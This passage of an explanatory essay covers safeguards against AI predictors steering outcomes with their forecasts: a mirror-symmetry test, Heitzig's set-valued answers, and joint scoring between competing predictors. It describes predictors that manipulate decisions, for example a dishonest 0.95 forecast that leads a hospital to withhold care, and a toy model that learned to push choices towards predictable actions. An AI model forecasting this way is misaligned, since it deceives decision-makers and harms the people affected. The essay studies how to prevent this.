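They also give a mathematical test for a predictor with no stake in outcomes. The predictor must treat two mirror-image futures alike if the starting assumptions do. In their example, a number moves up or down one step at a time, and if the predictor announces a chance between 1/4 and 3/4 of an upward step, that becomes the actual chance. A predictor could steer the number to 5 by announcing 3/4 whenever it is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above. The test rules this out because 5 and −5 are mirror images. It doesn't rule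 out steering towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

Much of the design is still a list of requirements. There is no finished algorithm for converting text into records, and the claim that the predictor will approach the right probabilities assumes enough data and computing power. Bengio and colleagues don't start from a pretrained language model, so a publisher can't simply add the design to an existing base model, but they suggest experiments that would train an existing model further on such records.

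### Answering with a set of numbers

Heitzig objects to asking what would happen if nobody learned the answer. People ask because they intend to read the answer, so the question describes a world they know they aren't in. Heitzig would instead accept the forecast's influence but remove the system's choice among fixed points by having it report a set of probabilities according to a rule specified in advance.

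In the startup example, the chance of success is 0.40 if the system gives no answer. The fixed points are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and only 0.8 is unstable.

It isn't enough to require that the actual chance falls somewhere in the reported set. The set containing only 0.1 meets this condition, and so does the set containing only 0.9, so the system would still have to choose. The range from 0 to 1 always meets it too, and says nothing. Heitzig's stricter condition is

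C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

where f(C′) is the chance of success if the founder and investors act on the set C′. They may narrow the answer C down to any part of it and act on that part. The resulting chance must still be in C, and C may contain nothing else.

The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists. To build it, the system starts with 0.40, the chance if it gives no answer. Announcing 0.40 lowers the chance to about 0.31, so the system adds 0.31 to the set. It then adds the chances that result from announcing 0.31 alone and both numbers together, and continues in the same way. The values fall towards 0.10 and never reach the two optimistic fixed points.

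This smallest set is the first of Heitzig's two candidate answers. It covers roughly 0.10 to 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. The other candidate treats all the fixed points equally by including 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 from the start, and covers everything from 0.10 to 0.90. Heitzig leaves open which is better. The smallest set is more informative, but it depends heavily on where the chance starts.

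Suppose that answers about the bank must be unbroken ranges and that depositors never react to a range more strongly than they would to some number in it. Heitzig proves that the smallest answer then runs from the undisturbed chance to the fixed point that repeated correction reaches. For this bank, the range is 0.05 to 0.10, which would calm depositors. For a weaker bank with an undisturbed chance of 0.60, the range is 0.60 to 0.95, and depositors who act on its midpoint would start a run.

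The even-handed answer for both banks is a range of 0.05 to 0.95. Either bank has an even chance of failing if depositors act on the midpoint, and will almost certainly fail if they act on the worst figure. The choice between the two rules can therefore still determine whether a bank survives, but the developer, not the system, makes that choice, and makes it once for all questions.

Heitzig suggests using such a rule in the Scientist AI's scaffold, though that scaffold releases a single number and would have to change. With a base model, the main difficulty is getting the reaction function. If a simulated short seller estimates how depositors will react, the short seller's motives can distort all of the estimates. Model probabilities would be a better source, but only one answer is published, so nobody can check the estimates for the others.

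### Scoring predictors against each other

A system trained to be accurate might still prefer predictable outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. The best-scoring prediction for these patients is exactly 70 percent, which leads the hospital to withhold the extra care.

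Asking for a separate prediction for each option doesn't remove the incentive, just as it didn't for the regulator deciding on a rescue. The predictor can give 0.95 as the chance of dying with extra care, so that the hospital withholds the care and never tests that prediction.

The proposed solution is to use two or more predictors and score each by its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Suppose one predictor dishonestly gives a probability of 0.95 if the hospital provides care, while its rival honestly gives 0.20. The hospital acts on the more favourable prediction and provides care. The dishonest predictor's expected squared-error loss is 0.72 and its rival's is 0.16, so the dishonest predictor's expected score is −0.56. If both had said 0.95, either could have gained 0.56 by telling the truth. Neither gains from making the outcome more predictable, because that improves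 both predictors' accuracy equally.

*Joint Scoring Rules* proves that a scoring rule can treat all outcomes alike and always lead the decision-maker to the best option only if it uses this kind of competition. Ordinary training for accuracy is therefore unlikely to produce the same honesty by accident.

The experiments used a toy problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, the model's accuracy across all the actions improved at first and then fell, because the model learned to push the decision towards actions that were easy to predict. Accuracy kept improving when predictions competed. Both predictions could come from one model, with some of its units randomly switched off to make them differ. Training this way also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster than training in which predictions had no influence on the decision. These results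 come only from the toy problem, and the proofs assume that all predictors have the same information.

Joint scoring doesn't apply directly to a base model, which has no score to maximize when it writes a forecast. A developer would have to train it further on the results of many forecasts and decisions, and it would then no longer be a base model. That training would also break the Scientist AI's rule against rewarding predictors for what happens after release. The method also needs someone who compares the predictions and then chooses an action, so it fits a regulator deciding on a rescue but not thousands of depositors acting separately.

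A publisher could instead describe the competition in the prompt, with two analysts whose pay depends on beating each other's accuracy. This would change the depicted authors without any training. But the competition gives the analysts a reason to be honest only if they have no larger stake in the outcome. If both have sold the bank's shares short, both profit from misleading the regulator, and the model may well depict them doing so.
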